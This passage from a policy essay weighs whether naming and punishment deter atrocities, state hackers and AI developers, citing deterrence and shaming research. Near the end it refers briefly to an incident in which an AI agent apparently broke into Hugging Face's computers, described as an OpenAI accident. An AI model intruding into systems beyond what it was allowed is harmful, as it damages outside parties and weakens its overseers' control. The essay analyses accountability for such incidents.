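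Late punishment is more likely to deter subordinates than leaders. A pilot or chemist gains much less from an attack than a president does, and can't count on asylum in Moscow. SNHR says that at least 387 government personnel took part in the chemical attacks, so a credible threat of prosecution might have made many people reluctant. The IIT keeps names out of its public reports, which protects people who may be innocent but weakens this deterrent. Privately warning officers that investigators have a file on them might preserve some of it.

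Evidence from the International Criminal Court partly supports this. In *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* (2016), Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons found that governments under the court's jurisdiction killed fewer civilians, especially as the court became more active. Some rebel groups responded too, mainly those that wanted legitimacy. The court had no jurisdiction over Syria because Syria never joined it and Russia and China vetoed a referral in 2014.

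The threat of a trial can also backfire, because a leader who expects prison after losing power has another reason to keep fighting. This is a weaker argument against prosecuting subordinates, who usually can't decide whether a war continues.

### Naming governments and hackers

Human rights research has found mixed effects from publicity without punishment. In *Sticks and Stones* (2008), Emilie Hafner-Burton compared 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. Governments that attracted public criticism often improved some political rights afterwards, but they rarely reduced killings and torture, and sometimes increased them. In *J'accuse!* (2012), Matthew Krain studied only genocides and mass political killings and found that international condemnation made them less severe. Perhaps the worst atrocities attract so much attention that their perpetrators start to fear intervention. If so, even Krain's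 result depends partly on expected enforcement.

China is the most encouraging case for hacking. In 2014 American prosecutors indicted five Chinese military officers for stealing company secrets. In September 2015, after reports that Washington was preparing sanctions, President Xi Jinping agreed that neither country would support such theft for commercial gain. FireEye counted more than 60 intrusions by Chinese groups in one month of 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016. The company thought Xi's military reforms had also contributed. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

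Edwards and colleagues interpret this case in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They suggest that the decline might show China was vulnerable to blame, but later say that indicting individuals may have had little effect on them or their government. Few of the people American prosecutors charge in such cases ever reach an American court. The indictments probably mattered because they made the threat of sanctions believable.

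Russia and North Korea have been much less responsive. Russia attacked satellite modems in Europe in 2022 even though the United States had indicted Russian military intelligence officers in 2018 and 2020. Edwards and colleagues quote President Obama doubting that public shaming would work on Russia. In 2018 the United States charged a North Korean programmer over several major attacks, but an indictment does little harm compared with what hacking can earn. According to the FBI, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025.

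Naming criminals can hurt them more when it changes what other people are legally allowed to do. In 2019 the United States sanctioned Evil Corp, a Russian hacking gang, making it illegal for American victims to pay its ransoms. The gang switched to ransomware that other groups also used, so that victims would not know whom they were paying. The sanctions evidently hurt the gang, but also gave it a strong reason to make attribution harder.

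### Do developers have more to lose?

AI developers should be easier to deter than governments or hackers, because they have known addresses, assets that courts can seize, and customers and investors who can leave. They also rarely intend the harm. For them, B is usually the time and money they save by skipping precautions, and a fairly modest penalty can outweigh that.

When a company's wrongdoing becomes public, customers and investors apparently punish it much more if it cheated them than if it harmed strangers. In studies by Jonathan Karpoff and colleagues, companies that broke environmental laws lost market value roughly equal to their legal penalties, so their reputations seem to have suffered little. When companies misled investors about their finances, the damage to their reputations was about 7.5 times the legal penalties.

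If AI companies are similar, naming alone won't make them careful enough about outsiders. When an AI agent breaks into a stranger's computers, the harm is more like pollution than accounting fraud. The developer's customers may be alarmed, but they haven't lost anything, and competitors' models may have the same problem. Courts and regulators would therefore have to provide most of the deterrence. California's claim that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards may worry investors more than the intrusion, because it concerns whether they can believe what the company tells them.

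Publicity can work well when penalties accompany it. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) studied press releases in which the American workplace safety regulator named companies it had fined heavily. After a release, similar workplaces nearby committed far fewer violations. The regulator would have needed about 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement. Like a developer in a lawsuit, these companies were identified and faced financial penalties, so this result is more relevant to AI companies than evidence from publicly naming governments.

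OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and signed agreements with outside assessors after the Hugging Face intrusion, but it's hard to know whether customers, investors, the threat of lawsuits or its own alarm led it to do so. A developer protected by its government, or one that gives its models away and has few customers, might feel much less pressure.

Lawsuits can give developers a strong incentive to hide accidents. Suppose that admitting an accident costs a company $20 million in lawsuits and lost business, and that outsiders would discover a hidden accident a quarter of the time. On average, the company gains by hiding it unless discovery would cost more than $80 million. OpenAI had a good reason to come forward because Hugging Face already had evidence pointing to OpenAI. An accident that harms nobody outside the company is much easier to hide, so the law should punish concealment far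 more heavily than the accident itself and protect employees who report it.
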